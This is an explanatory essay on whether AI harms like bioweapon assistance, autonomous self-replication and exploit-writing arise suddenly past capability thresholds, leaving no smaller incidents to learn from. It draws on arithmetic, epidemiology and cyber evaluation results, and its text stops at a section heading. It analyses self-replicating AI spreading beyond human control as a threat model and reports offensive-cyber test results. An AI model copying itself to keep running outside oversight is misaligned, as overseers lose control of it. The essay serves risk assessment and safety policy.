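# Do some AI dangers appear suddenly, without smaller incidents first?

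## What does it mean for an AI danger to have a threshold?

An AI danger has a threshold if AI systems can do almost no harm of that kind below a certain level of ability, and severe harm above it. Some researchers think that help with making biological weapons is one such danger. Another candidate is software that copies itself from computer to computer and keeps itself running. If these dangers do have thresholds, AI could improve gradually for years without causing any incidents of these kinds, and then one more similar-sized improvement could make a catastrophe possible.

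The claim matters because engineers, regulators and insurers learn how to make technologies safe mostly from things that have gone wrong. When a part cracks on one aircraft, for example, investigators work out why and airlines inspect the rest. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries for lessons the United States could apply to AI. Learning this way depends on small harms coming before large ones and happening in much the same way. If they don't, there may be no useful report until after a catastrophe.

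### The vocabulary

A capability is something an AI system can do, at some level of skill and under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a model with web access and specialist software can do things it cannot do alone.

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when AI is added to the tools they already have. Suppose a student with textbooks and a search engine has a 2% chance of completing a laboratory procedure, and a 10% chance with a chatbot as well (both numbers are invented). The chatbot's uplift for that student is 8 percentage points. A professional who already has a 90% chance without help can gain at most 10 points. Uplift therefore depends on both the person and the model, so a model may be dangerous when one group uses it but add little for another.

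A capability threshold is a level of AI ability above which a given severe harm becomes possible or much more likely. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this in terms of uplift, meaning that access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Holden Karnofsky quantifies "severe" by looking for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial likelihood of doing more than $10 billion.

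Several AI developers publish safety frameworks, policies that state which capability thresholds call for which safeguards. People choose where to set these thresholds, just as lawmakers choose a speed limit even though driving gets more dangerous gradually as speed increases. A company can also set a threshold for a danger that appears suddenly, the way ice on a pond holds until it breaks. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) asks that thresholds be convenient to measure and that experts be able to agree on whether a test result exceeds them. A threshold can meet both requirements even if the danger grows gradually, so the thresholds in company policies are not evidence that harm jumps at those points.

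A precursor incident is a smaller harmful event that comes before a possible catastrophe and arises in the same way. When a lawyer files a brief full of court cases that a chatbot made up, AI has done harm, but nobody learns anything about epidemics from it, because an epidemic would arise in a different way. The online essay *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes this point further. It argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more able than any human, would leave no room for recovery, so any disaster that could serve as a warning would almost necessarily come from a much weaker system. People might then draw the wrong lesson from it. After an attack with an AI-assisted bioweapon, for instance, AI companies might argue that they must hurry to build better defensive AI.

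A near miss is an event that could have caused harm by the same route but did not. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), makes a similar distinction between AI incidents, which involve actual harm, and AI hazards, which involve potential harm. The British trade association techUK's summary describes a serious AI hazard as one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

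For nuclear power plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts a number on how plausibly an event could have led to harm. Under its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, staff review operating events and calculate the probability of damage to the reactor core, given what had already gone wrong. If equipment was out of order but nothing else happened, they calculate how much that raised the probability. If the result is one in a million or more, they call the event a precursor, even if it harmed nobody and would count as a near miss under the definition above. The method relies on a detailed model of how failures in a plant combine. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes comprehensive risk models for AI as extremely difficult to develop, so whether an odd event was a near miss is often a matter of argument.

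### Three ways for harm to rise

Harm might grow in proportion to AI's ability, or at an accelerating rate, or it might stay near zero and then become severe. The table shows each pattern over the same five steps of ability. The numbers are invented units of expected harm per year, and AI is assumed to spend one year at each step.

| Step of ability | In proportion | Accelerating | Near zero, then severe |
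|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 32 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 48 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 64 | 40 | 1 |
| 5 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Total before step 5 | 160 | 75 | 1 |

All three patterns reach 80 units of harm at step 5. Under proportional growth, society has already suffered twice that much harm in total before step 5, and has had four years to pass laws and build defences. Accelerating growth leaves less time, but harm doubles at each step, and anyone who notices the doubling by step 3 can predict the 80. Smaller harms still come first, even though people often call this kind of growth sudden. Under the last pattern, harm is zero for the first three steps, so a forecaster who extends the trend predicts zero for step 4, and the single unit of harm that occurs then gives little idea of what follows.

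Even that single unit of damage may never occur. It could be the expected damage from a 1-in-80 chance of an event that does 80 units, in which case the year at step 4 would most likely pass with no harm.

The shape of any picture like this depends on how one measures ability. If step 5 were divided into fifty smaller steps, the sudden change would look gradual. "Steep" only has meaning relative to a unit that people care about, such as the improvement from one model release to the next, or the improvement made while a parliament debates a law.

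### What exactly jumps

Four things can increase suddenly: the score on a test, the ability the test is meant to measure, the expected harm (roughly, the likelihood of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity), and the harm people actually observe. People arguing about sudden danger go wrong when they treat a jump in one of these as a jump in another.

A model's test score can jump even when its ability improves gradually, for example because the test gives no credit for partly correct answers. A high score can also overstate an ability. In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that GPT-4's reported place in the top tenth of bar exam takers showed very little about whether it could practise law. Karnofsky similarly argues that a model that can answer questions about weapons may still be far from able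 to guide an amateur reliably through making one.

A model's ability can rise without much change in expected harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares leading developers' cyberattack thresholds and finds that OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional severe harm to expect. A model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* argues that estimating expected harm from ability takes separate work, and attempts it for the case of a lone attacker, or a very small group, who engineers a virus to start an epidemic.

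Expected harm can also jump while a model's abilities stay the same. If a company makes the model open-weight, so that anyone can download and run its trained parameters, people its safeguards used to block have the same ability as everyone else that same day. Expected harm can fall if hospitals, software makers or laboratories improve their defences. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that the choice of thresholds will change over time, partly for this reason.

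When harm is observed also depends on luck. If a danger stayed constant at an average of one catastrophe every fifty years, the record would probably show decades without a catastrophe and then a sudden one, even if AI had not changed. A sudden disaster is therefore weak evidence that the danger began at a threshold in AI ability, and a decade without one is weak evidence of safety.

A harm can be abrupt as ability rises without being abrupt in time. Call the improvement needed to take a harm from very unlikely to likely its transition width, and suppose that width is two steps. If AI gains one step every four years, the change takes eight years. If it gains four steps a year, the change takes six months. Even the proportional pattern in the table would feel sudden if AI gained all five steps between two elections, so some of what people describe as a threshold is just fast progress. Slower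 progress would help in both cases because AI would spend longer in the range of ability where smaller harms can occur, but it would not widen that range.

### Two claims in one

"This danger will arrive without warning" combines the claim that expected harm rises steeply with ability and the claim that no visible smaller events come first. Either can be true while the other is false.

The expected harm from AI could rise steeply even after plenty of warning signs. For example, AI might get many would-be attackers most of the way to a weapon, with all of them failing at the last stage. Expected harm would then be close to zero, and one further improvement could raise it sharply. Before that improvement, police might already be finding makeshift laboratories, and hospitals might be treating people who had poisoned themselves.

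Suppose instead that the yearly chance of somebody releasing an engineered epidemic virus rises gradually, from 0.1% to 0.2% to 0.3%. If a successful release nearly always kills a very large number of people, there will still be few smaller incidents to learn from. Smaller incidents would be rare because of the size of each event, so they would remain rare even if AI improved smoothly.

Precursor incidents also need to be visible, because they give no warning if nobody recognises or reports them. Doctors might mistake a small AI-assisted outbreak for a natural one, and a company might not disclose an embarrassing near miss. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

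A developer deciding when to add safeguards needs to know how steeply the danger rises, but a legislature that plans to wait for evidence of harm depends much more on whether smaller incidents will happen first and whether anyone will notice them.

### Two candidates and a contrast

The two main candidates for a threshold look steep for different reasons. Making a biological weapon is roughly an all-steps task, meaning that it fails if any single step fails, so an amateur whom an AI has helped through nearly all of the work still has no weapon. Autonomous replication means an AI system copying itself to new computers and keeping itself running there without human help. Whether the copies spread depends on the reproduction number, which is the average number of new copies each copy produces. The population dies out if this number is below one and grows if it is above one, so a small gain in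 ability can matter a great deal if it raises the number past one.

The World Internet Conference lists self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities among its catastrophic risks, which it says have not appeared as frequent real-world incidents in the way that fraud, fabricated information and cyberattacks have. We would expect this if the dangers appear only past a threshold, but also if they are remote or overblown, so the lack of frequent incidents cannot settle the matter.

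Cybercrime, by contrast, causes harm of every size, from one emptied bank account to a company that cannot operate. Since April 2025, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation has recorded campaigns that use AI-generated voices to impersonate senior officials and gain access to accounts, information or money. An OECD monitor of media reports, which covers AI incidents and hazards of all kinds, logged about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026, according to the World Internet Conference. Press attention affects those totals, so they are a poor measure of how fast harm is growing, but they do show that there are many incidents to learn from. Karnofsky describes how early fraud incidents might lead banks to spend more on detection, some of it using the same AI, before the losses become too large. But his list of tripwires also includes two cyber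 capabilities, one of them a dramatic improvement in what a moderately resourced state could do, so a field with many small incidents may still have a threshold for its largest harms.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who view AI as a "normal technology", instead expect weak or badly behaved systems to fail visibly first. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that organisations will demand reliable performance in less critical work before using a system for consequential decisions, and that a system without common sense will fail those earlier tests.

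## How can steady progress produce a sudden rise in harm?

Weak systems tend to fail first, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But their failures cause smaller harms only when partial success does partial damage, as when a thief gets into half the accounts on a list. When a task requires every step to succeed, as making a biological weapon does, the success rate can stay near zero through years of improvement and then climb quickly, even though the AI's skill at each step improves gradually.

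### Tasks in which every step must work

Suppose a task has n steps, a person using AI completes each step with probability p, and a single failure ruins the whole task. If failures are independent, the chance of completing the task is p^n.

| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 12% | almost 0 |
| 95% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
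| 99.5% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |

In the 20-step task, raising the success rate on each step from 80% to 90% adds 11 percentage points to the chance of completing the whole task, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds 70.

The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this arithmetic in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because one of its thousands of components, the O-rings, malfunctioned in cold weather. In his model, small differences in skill produce large differences in output and wages, largely because a firm cannot replace one good worker with two mediocre ones. If several clumsy attackers could make up for one careful one, success would rise more gently with skill.

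The formula also implies that, for any long task, raising the success rate from 1% to 50% takes about 2.7 halvings of the error rate per step, regardless of the number of steps. Let e be the error rate per step, so that e = 1 − p. When e is small, the chance of success is roughly exp(−ne), meaning 2.718 raised to the power −ne. Halving e halves the exponent, which takes the square root of the success rate, so a 1% chance becomes 10%, then 32%, then 56%, then 75%. A 200-step task needs an error rate ten times lower than a 20-step task to reach 1%, which takes about 3.3 more halvings, but its success rate then climbs just as fast.

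The best-known data on how long a halving takes in practice come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a time horizon for each system, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Nearly all of the tasks involve software. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a simple model fits METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. In this model, an AI system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time. Doubling the length of the task then squares the success rate, so a system with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Doubling the horizon means halving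 the failure rate per minute. At seven months per halving, the success rate on a task of fixed length would rise from 1% to 50% in about 19 months.

Ord has since accepted, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), that the failure rate probably falls the further a system gets into a task. He did so after another researcher refitted the data. The new model has an extra parameter, k, which equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is lower if the rate falls. The fitted value of k is about 0.6 for AI systems and 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, each doubling of the horizon divides the exponent by about 1.5 instead of 2, and the climb from 1% to 50% takes about 4.5 doublings, or 32 months at the same pace.

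That may be too slow for any particular task, because the curve averages over many tasks, some of them much harder than others of the same length. Ord pointed out in 2025 that such averaging makes the failure rate appear to fall even if it is constant within every task. Some evidence suggests that success on a single task rises more sharply than the average. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker has one task to complete, and the climb for that task could be much shorter than 32 months.

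### When people can check and repeat steps

The simple formula allows only one attempt at each step, but people on real projects can often try again. In the 20-step task with an 80% chance of success per step, the chance of completing the whole task was 1%. If the person notices every failure and can repeat each step once, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole task succeeds 44% of the time. With two repeats allowed per step, the whole task succeeds 85% of the time.

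So repeats make the rise happen at a lower level of skill, and also make it steeper. With one repeat allowed, a step fails only if both tries fail, which happens with probability e². Halving e now cuts that probability to a quarter, so two halvings raise the chance of success from 1% to 32% and then to 75%. This matters for AI because systems seem to have been getting more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes at the same time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that these two improvements appear to be the main drivers of longer horizons.

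Repeated attempts only help if somebody notices the mistake, though. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes small early errors, such as a missing filter in a database query, that AI systems keep reusing as if they were correct, so the final answer is consistent but wrong. Fixing mistakes also adds work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. A second try may also fail for the same reason as the first, for example because the system still lacks a piece of knowledge it needs. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) looked at repeated runs of the same system on the same METR task. If the runs were independent, about 60% of these sets should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

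Steps within one attempt are not independent either. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Almost every model got the first turn right, but by the fifteenth turn even the best model in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Planted errors did not have this effect on models that reasoned in writing before answering.

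In a task where every step must work, errors after the first make no difference because the task has already failed. If errors cluster in certain attempts, a flawless attempt is therefore more likely than p^n suggests when p is the average success rate per step. Suppose half of all attempts have perfect steps and the other half have steps that work 90% of the time. The average is 95%, for which p^n gives a 36% chance of completing twenty steps, but the actual chance is 56%. Clustering is harmful in tasks where people were relying on errors being repaired.

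The formula has a bigger problem when some steps are much harder than others. If nineteen steps each work 99% of the time and one works 5% of the time, the task succeeds about 4% of the time, and perfecting the nineteen easy steps raises that only to 5%. A large rise therefore depends on when AI starts to help with the hard step, and for a biological weapon, finding that out requires laboratory trials.

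### Processes that spread themselves

A different mechanism produces a steep rise in cases of an infection, or in copies of a program that copies itself. One case leads to an average of R new cases, where R is the reproduction number, those lead to R², and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first case, is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R). That makes 2 cases at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. Raising R from 0.9 to 0.99, an increase of only 10%, multiplies the expected outbreak by ten.

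When R is above 1, the sum has no limit, but any one outbreak may still die out by luck. If the number of new cases from each existing case follows a Poisson distribution (the usual pattern for independent chance events), a single case at R = 1.1 has about an 18% chance of starting an outbreak that grows without limit. The chance is lower if cases vary more in how much they spread. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) gives a formula that puts it at 9%. *Epidemic Risk from Cholera Introductions into Mexico* also allows for arriving cases that fail to start a major outbreak when R is above 1. A few outbreaks that die out are therefore poor evidence that R is still below 1. With an 18% chance each time, five separate introductions would all die out 38% of the time.

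Outbreaks get larger as R approaches the threshold of 1, so a process of this kind gives more warning when R passes through values just below 1 than when it jumps over them. Arinaminpathy and McLean simulated an animal virus that repeatedly infects people and needs three mutations before it can cause a pandemic. In the gradual version, R went from 0 to 0.1 to 0.9 to 2. In the abrupt version, it stayed at 0.1 until the last mutation took it straight to 2. One run of the abrupt version had 6,173 introductions before the pandemic, and only 0.16% of the outbreaks, about ten, went beyond two cases. In the gradual version, the stage at 0.9 produced much larger outbreaks that ended by themselves. When the researchers made the final mutation ten times rarer, so that the virus spent longer at that stage, outbreak sizes ranged more widely still.

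While R is below 1, outbreaks average ten cases or more only if R is at least 0.9, so an improvement that raises R by more than 11% can take it from below 0.9 to above 1 in one step. If a new model made an AI system's copies twice as successful at spreading, R might go from 0.6, where the average chain contains 2.5 copies, to 1.2. A large jump also makes the outbreak harder to stop. At R = 1.1, preventing a little over 9% of new cases is enough to bring R below 1, while at R = 2 more than half must be prevented.

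Counting incidents may not reveal that R is nearing 1, even when it rises slowly. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity*, studied monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where R was about 0.3 in the early 1980s. Cases had since risen twentyfold, either because people were passing on the virus more easily or because more of them were catching it from animals. The total number of cases could not distinguish between these explanations, but the number in each chain of infection could, and it gave the same estimate of R as detailed contact tracing. The same would hold for self-copying software, where a hundred copies that each fail immediately are much less worrying than one copy with ninety-nine descendants.

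### Many attackers

This section has so far considered a single attacker or a single virus. Real attackers differ in skill, money and equipment, so their combined harm rises more gradually than the harm from any one of them.

Suppose seven attackers each attempt a task of 1,000 small steps. The most skilled fails 0.2% of the steps, and the failure rate doubles with each less skilled attacker, up to 12.8%. AI then repeatedly halves everyone's failure rate.

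| Halvings of the error rate | Middle attacker's success | Average success of all seven | Chance that at least one of the seven succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0 | 2% | 15% |
| 1 | almost 0 | 7% | 46% |
| 2 | 2% | 16% | 79% |
| 3 | 14% | 27% | 95% |
| 4 | 37% | 40% | 99% |
| 5 | 61% | 53% | almost 100% |

The middle attacker goes from 2% to 61% in three halvings, while the average takes five to go from 2% to 53%. If each success does moderate damage, as in fraud, the average matters, and society sees losses build up as the best criminals succeed first. The last column matters instead if a single success would be a catastrophe. It also rises steeply, and does so sooner because the rise begins with the most skilled attacker.

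Differences in attackers' skill smooth the rise in harm only if the skilled ones try. If the people who could succeed with a little help don't want to attack, only the less skilled are left, and the early incidents don't happen. AI may also make attackers more alike, because when they all follow the same model's instructions, their mistakes depend more on the model and less on the person.

The number of attackers can rise as well. In *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) assume that each group with access to a dangerous technology has the same small chance p of causing a catastrophe each year. With n groups and T years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^(nT). With 100 groups and a chance of 1 in 100,000 each, it takes about a century to reach 10%. In another example, the number of groups nearly triples every two years, and the cumulative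 chance climbs from 1.4% to 76% in eight years. At each point, that calculation assumes the current number of groups had existed from the start. Correcting this delays the climb by three or four years, but it still takes only about nine. Shovelain and Turchin also think that smaller catastrophes could come first and halt the technology, which would give some warning but do terrible harm.

### Few attempts

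A rise in danger can also go unseen because people rarely attempt an attack. Suppose someone attempts a particular attack once every two years on average, and AI raises its chance of success from 1% to 60% over eighteen months. On average, there would be 0.75 attempts in that period, and if attempts happen at random, there is a 47% chance of none. If the success rate rises linearly, the chance of at least one failed attempt is only about 41%. Once the success rate reaches 60%, successful attacks would occur every 3.3 years on average.

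A failed attempt might not help much anyway, because failure is the more likely result whether the success rate is 1% or 40%. Investigators would learn more from how far the attackers got, just as the lengths of transmission chains were more informative than case counts for monkeypox.

A long record of failures also has limits as evidence. Arinaminpathy and McLean calculated the highest chance of a pandemic per introduction that would still make an unbroken record of failures at least as likely as not. That chance is 13% after five failures and 0.7% after a hundred. It never reaches zero, and failures after the first hundred lower it only slightly. Their calculation also assumes that the chance stays the same. Failures by people using last year's AI models are weak evidence about people using this year's.

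The expected number of precursor incidents is the number of attempts per year, multiplied by the years the climb takes and by the share of attempts that cause a smaller harm people correctly identify. If that share is one in four, the example gives 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.25, or about 0.19 incidents, and an 83% chance of seeing none. If the same climb took fifteen years, the expected number would be 1.9. By contrast, if criminals attempted a fraud 10,000 times a year, banks would see about 8 successes a month at a 1% success rate, and about 22 in the first month of the climb.

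### Would smaller disasters come first anyway?

Another reason to expect small events first, whatever AI's ability, is that small events outnumber large ones in some kinds of disaster. In these, the chance that an event exceeds size x falls as x^−a, where a is a fixed number. If a = 1, there are 1,000 events with more than 10 deaths for every one with more than 10,000. If a = 0.5, there are only about 32, and if a = 2, there are a million. If a is 1 or more, waiting for evidence looks fairly safe, because at most 1 in 1,000 events with more than 10 deaths would have more than 10,000. Data on past attacks can show what a has been for terrorism.

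Outbreaks of a contagious pathogen need not follow this pattern. To kill ten times as many people with a bomb, an attacker generally needs a bigger bomb or a bigger crowd, and either is harder to arrange. With a pathogen, the attacker makes one release and infected people then spread it to others. At R = 2, again with Poisson numbers, about 20% of single introductions die out, after fewer than two cases on average. The other 80% keep growing until immunity, changes in behaviour or a public health response stops them. Medium-sized outbreaks are rare unless the response is quick, so there is no long series of them to learn from. Outbreak sizes follow the pattern over a wide range only when R is very close to 1, and then a is 0.5.

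The value of a also comes from past attacks, made with the tools available at the time, so it may be a good guide to the next conventional bombing but a poor one to an attack that was impossible before.

### Comparing the transition width with releases and attempts

The first step in judging whether a particular danger would arrive without warning is to estimate its transition width, such as the improvement needed to raise the success rate from 1% to 50%. Dividing this width by the typical gain between model releases gives the number of releases during the climb. Multiplying the length of the climb in years by the number of attempts per year gives the number of attempts during it. For something that copies itself, the width is the increase in R from the level at which chains of copies become long enough to notice to R = 1.

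Software tasks give a rough idea of the gain per release. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast that the leading time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought this was much too low. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. That is a gain of 1.3 doublings, although the margin of error for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which relies on a language model's estimates of how long people would take, shows smaller gains of 0.3 to 0.6 doublings between successive leading models from September 2024 to February 2026. Over that period, the horizon doubled every 4.8 months.

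Under Ord's original model, going from 1% to 50% takes 2.7 doublings. That is about two releases with gains as large as the one Cotra described, or four to nine releases at the WeirdML rate. Under his revised model, it takes about four large releases, or seven to fifteen smaller ones. One ordinary release would not be enough in any of these cases, but two unusually good ones might be, and they could come within half a year.

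These figures are rough. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the gains of the newest models are hard to read from its chart. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The doubling time seems more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human completion times in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10%, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3. It is also unclear how well these findings apply to work with cells and chemicals, where some errors come from manual technique.

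Still, tests can show a danger growing gradually even if no smaller incident comes first. At one doubling every 4.8 months, the climb takes between 13 and 22 months, depending on which of Ord's models is right. A developer that tested every leading AI model would probably catch several of them partway up. If people attempt the attack once every two years, a government waiting for an incident could expect between 0.5 and 0.9 attempts in that time, and most such attempts might never become known.

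## Do dangerous abilities themselves arrive suddenly?

When every step of a task must work, gradual gains in skill are enough to make success rise suddenly. Some researchers have argued that the skills themselves also appear suddenly as AI models get bigger. If so, developers would get even less warning, because testing a model on each step separately might show no sign of a skill until the model already had it.

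### The debate over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected dozens of examples. Smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, for instance, got almost no short arithmetic problems right, but the version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did much better. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extending the trend from smaller models.

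Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exactly correct answer, and the other only if the model rated the correct option as the most likely. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the jump became a smooth improvement. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

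Suppose six models, each better than the last, write out ten-digit answers to arithmetic problems, and errors in different digits are independent.

| Model | Digits right | Whole answers right | Chance of scoring zero on a 20-question test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 98% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% | 89% |
| 3 | 70% | 3% | 56% |
| 4 | 80% | 11% | 10% |
| 5 | 90% | 35% | almost 0 |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

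The models improve by 10 percentage points each time when scored by digits. When they are scored by whole answers, the first two improvements add a total of 3 points and the last two add a total of 89. A test with few questions makes the change look even more abrupt, because each of the first three models would probably score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues also made this point about small tests.

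Average scores can also hide jumps. If a benchmark covers 100 skills and models suddenly gain a new one each month, the average score rises by a steady one point a month. A smooth rise in general ability therefore doesn't rule out sudden jumps in particular abilities, including dangerous ones.

The reply by Schaeffer and colleagues doesn't remove the main worry about harm, because some harms require getting every step right. A safe with a ten-digit combination stays shut if only nine digits are correct, so an all-or-nothing score suits predictions of burglary. For other harms, such as fraud, partial success still does damage.

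The reply does offer a better way to forecast. Anyone who knew that successive models got 70%, 80% and 90% of the digits right could have predicted the jump in fully correct answers, but only if they had known in advance to count digits. Knowing what to count is easy for arithmetic and much harder for a skill like finding an unknown flaw in a program.

Later work suggests that some jumps are real, though partly due to chance. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many small models that differed only in their random starting point. On tasks with longer inputs than any in training, some models learned a general method while others of the same size mostly failed. The share that succeeded changed gradually as size increased. A developer that trains only one model at its largest size would see only whether that model had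 the skill.

### Exploit-writing

An exploit is an attack that uses a flaw in software. Writing one is a good test of the argument because an exploit either works or doesn't, and because developers publish a lot of results.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a security model based on its general model GPT-6 Astra, in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives two comparisons from OpenAI's announcement. GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same supporting software. On ExploitGym, a benchmark built from 898 real flaws, it scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber's result was 5.7 times the older model's in the first comparison and 1.5 times in the second.

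These comparisons use different older models, the general GPT-5.6 Sol and the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber, but that explains very little of the gap. The security company Penligent gives Sol's ExploitGym score as 30.3%. GPT-6 Cyber's score is therefore 1.6 times Sol's, while its number of Linux exploits is 5.7 times Sol's.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from what each test counts. In ExploitGym, the model is given a flaw and has to write an exploit for it. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a Linux search in which AI agents also had to find the flaws and confirm that they were real. A flaw adds to the total only if it gets through every stage, so a model that did 1.8 times as well at each of three stages would produce 5.8 times as many exploits. Also, a score of 30.3% can grow at most 3.3 times before it reaches 100%, while a count can keep growing for as long as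 there are flaws to find and money to pay for the search. The run that produced the 948 cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw.

Several organisations have tested both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so the two models can be compared on different measures. Three of the tests below come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests models' attacking skills. The last comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

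| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short evasion tasks | 51% | 52% | Irregular |
| ExploitGym | 30% | 42% | Penligent |
| FrontierCyber: breaking into real software and devices | 15% | 38% | Irregular |
| CyScenarioBench: attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% | Irregular |
| Zero Energy: attacking a simulated, well-secured network | 0% | 100% of completed runs | AISI |

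How large the change looks depends on the row, from no change in the first to a seemingly new ability in the last. The last row seems to exaggerate the change, since Sol could already complete about a quarter of the long attacks in CyScenarioBench. AISI's earlier tests also included partial success. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, was the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and it succeeded in three attempts in ten, according to gentic news' *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds*. Success at whole attacks therefore went from none to some to nearly all, but within a few months.

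Tests ranked from easy to hard can give early warning if models pass the easy ones first. Irregular sorts FrontierCyber's problems by predicted difficulty, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy ones, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. The ranking evidently did not match how difficult the problems were for that model. GPT-6 Astra then solved 63% of the easy problems, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Neither model solved any problem in the top category, Elite, so the results give little idea of how far models are from that level.

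Anthropic's own figures for Mythos Preview vary just as much from test to test. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026) compares it with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, at turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, the score rose only from 67% to 83%. Another test graded attacks from 1 (a simple crash) to 5 (full control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached grade 1 in 150 to 175 cases and grade 2 in about 100, while Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at those two grades. At grade 5, the count rose from zero to ten.

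That graded test shows how partial credit can give a warning. One Anthropic model caused many crashes in the test before a later one became the first to take full control of a program. The crashes showed that models were making progress, but not how many releases away full control was.

Some releases also add much more ability than others. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles based on breaking into computer systems, rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports no new threshold in finding severe flaws, because GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe ones that GPT-5.6 Sol found. The next model, Astra, more than doubled Sol's FrontierCyber score. The average gain per release is therefore a poor guide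 to the largest gain a single release might bring.

### Faster progress in pretraining

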